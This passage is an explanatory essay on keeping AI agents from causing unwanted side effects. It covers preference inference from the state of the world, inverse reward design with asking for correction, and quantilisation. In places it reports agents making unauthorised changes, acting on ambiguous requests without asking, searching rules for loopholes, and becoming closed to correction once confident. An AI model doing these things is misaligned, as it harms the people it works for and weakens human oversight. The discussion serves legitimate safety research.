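An unbroken vase in a busy room is evidence that people have been walking around it. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) use this kind of evidence to infer people's preferences. Their algorithm models what people might have done before the robot arrived, and favours the preferences that would best explain how they left things.

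*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) illustrates the method with a robot that could reach its destination by crossing a carpet that has no footprints. Suppose people who didn't care about the carpet would walk on it half the times they crossed the room, and people who did care would always go around. After six crossings, the chance of a clean carpet would be 1 in 64 if people didn't care, so a clean carpet would favour the explanation that they did care by 64 to 1. After one crossing, the ratio would be only 2 to 1, so the method works best in places that people have used for a long time.

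Inferring people's preferences from the starting state addresses misspecification because it fills in what the designer left out. It can also distinguish between changes, which a general penalty can't, and Shah and colleagues' robot could learn tasks to do as well as things to avoid. But people don't choose everything around them, so a robot could infer that people living near a polluted river wanted it that way when they had no way to clean it. Krakovna and colleagues also expect an agent using this method to resist other people's changes, as in the sushi test, because it treats the starting state as the one people prefer. Shah and colleagues tested the method only in small demonstration environments. In more recent work, such as *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), household agents infer unstated preferences from a few examples of what a person does.

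### An agent that is not sure what it wants

A designer can also have the agent treat its stated objective as evidence about what people want. In inverse reward design, the agent considers every objective that would have led to the same behaviour in the settings the designer had in mind. If a cleaning robot was designed for offices without aquariums, these objectives would give similar scores to its effects on desks but different scores to its effects on fish, so it would have a reason to be careful around a fish tank.

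Suppose an agent can either go ahead with an action or ask first. Going ahead gains 1 but, with probability p, also does 200 worth of damage. Asking reduces the payoff by 0.1, and the agent holds back if the answer is no. On average, going ahead is worth 1 − 200p and asking is worth (1 − p) − 0.1. If p is 1 percent, these values are −1 and 0.89. The agent should ask whenever p is above roughly 1 in 2,000.

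The agent should also stop asking once its estimate of p falls below that, even if the estimate is wrong. This kind of agent is open to correction only while it is uncertain. Turner and colleagues note that this openness depends on a correct description of the possible human preferences, since an agent that never considered the true preferences can become confident in false ones. Inverse reward design also assumes that the stated objective was right in the original settings, so it would not have helped if the designer had forgotten the vase. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) credits it with avoiding side effects "to some degree", which seems fair.

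Like the previous approach, this one deals mainly with misspecification. If the agent actually accepts correction, people can also repair a badly learned goal after they notice it. But training has to instil the willingness to defer, and today's agents often lack it. Even after being told to ask, they acted on more than a third of ambiguous requests. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, no version of the trained model learned to ask when it was unclear which contact the user meant.

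### Trying less hard

Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, changes how an agent pursues its objective but leaves the objective as it is. The agent takes a set of ordinary actions, such as things a person might do, ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. If one ordinary action in a million is disastrous and q is 1 percent, the chance of disaster is at most 1 in 10,000. This limit holds even if every disastrous action is in the top 1 percent, and the designer doesn't need to know which actions are disastrous.

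In general the risk grows by a factor of at most 1/q, so this limit is useful only if ordinary actions are very safe. If the agent drew its actions from the behaviour of the eleven office models, which made unauthorised changes in 15.2 percent of runs, a q of 1 percent would guarantee nothing, because the limit would be above 100 percent. The risk also accumulates over thousands of choices.

This approach limits the damage from all three gaps but closes none of them. That is consistent with Marklund and colleagues' result that the right limit on an agent's capability can avoid catastrophe and still leave the agent useful. The agent still has its faulty objective. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) experimented on models that searched for loopholes in rules, and found that restraints during training narrowed or slowed the search without fundamentally changing what the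 models were optimising.

### Trials on ordinary work

A convincing test would use tasks sampled from people's real work and run them in copies of those people's files and calendars. The owners would say afterwards which changes they minded and which they welcomed, so that nobody could train the agent on the answers. Researchers would have to report how much work the agent completed as well as the damage it caused, because an agent can avoid causing damage by doing nothing.

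General penalties would pass the trial if they reduced unwelcome changes and kept most of the welcome ones, even on tasks that require large changes. Inferring preferences is hardest when nothing indicates that something matters to its owners, such as an untouched folder that holds the only copy of a contract. An uncertain agent should ask about ambiguous requests but not clear ones, and should stop when someone interrupts it partway through a task. Researchers could test limited optimisation by varying q and repeating the trial with more capable models, to see whether a safe setting remains safe.
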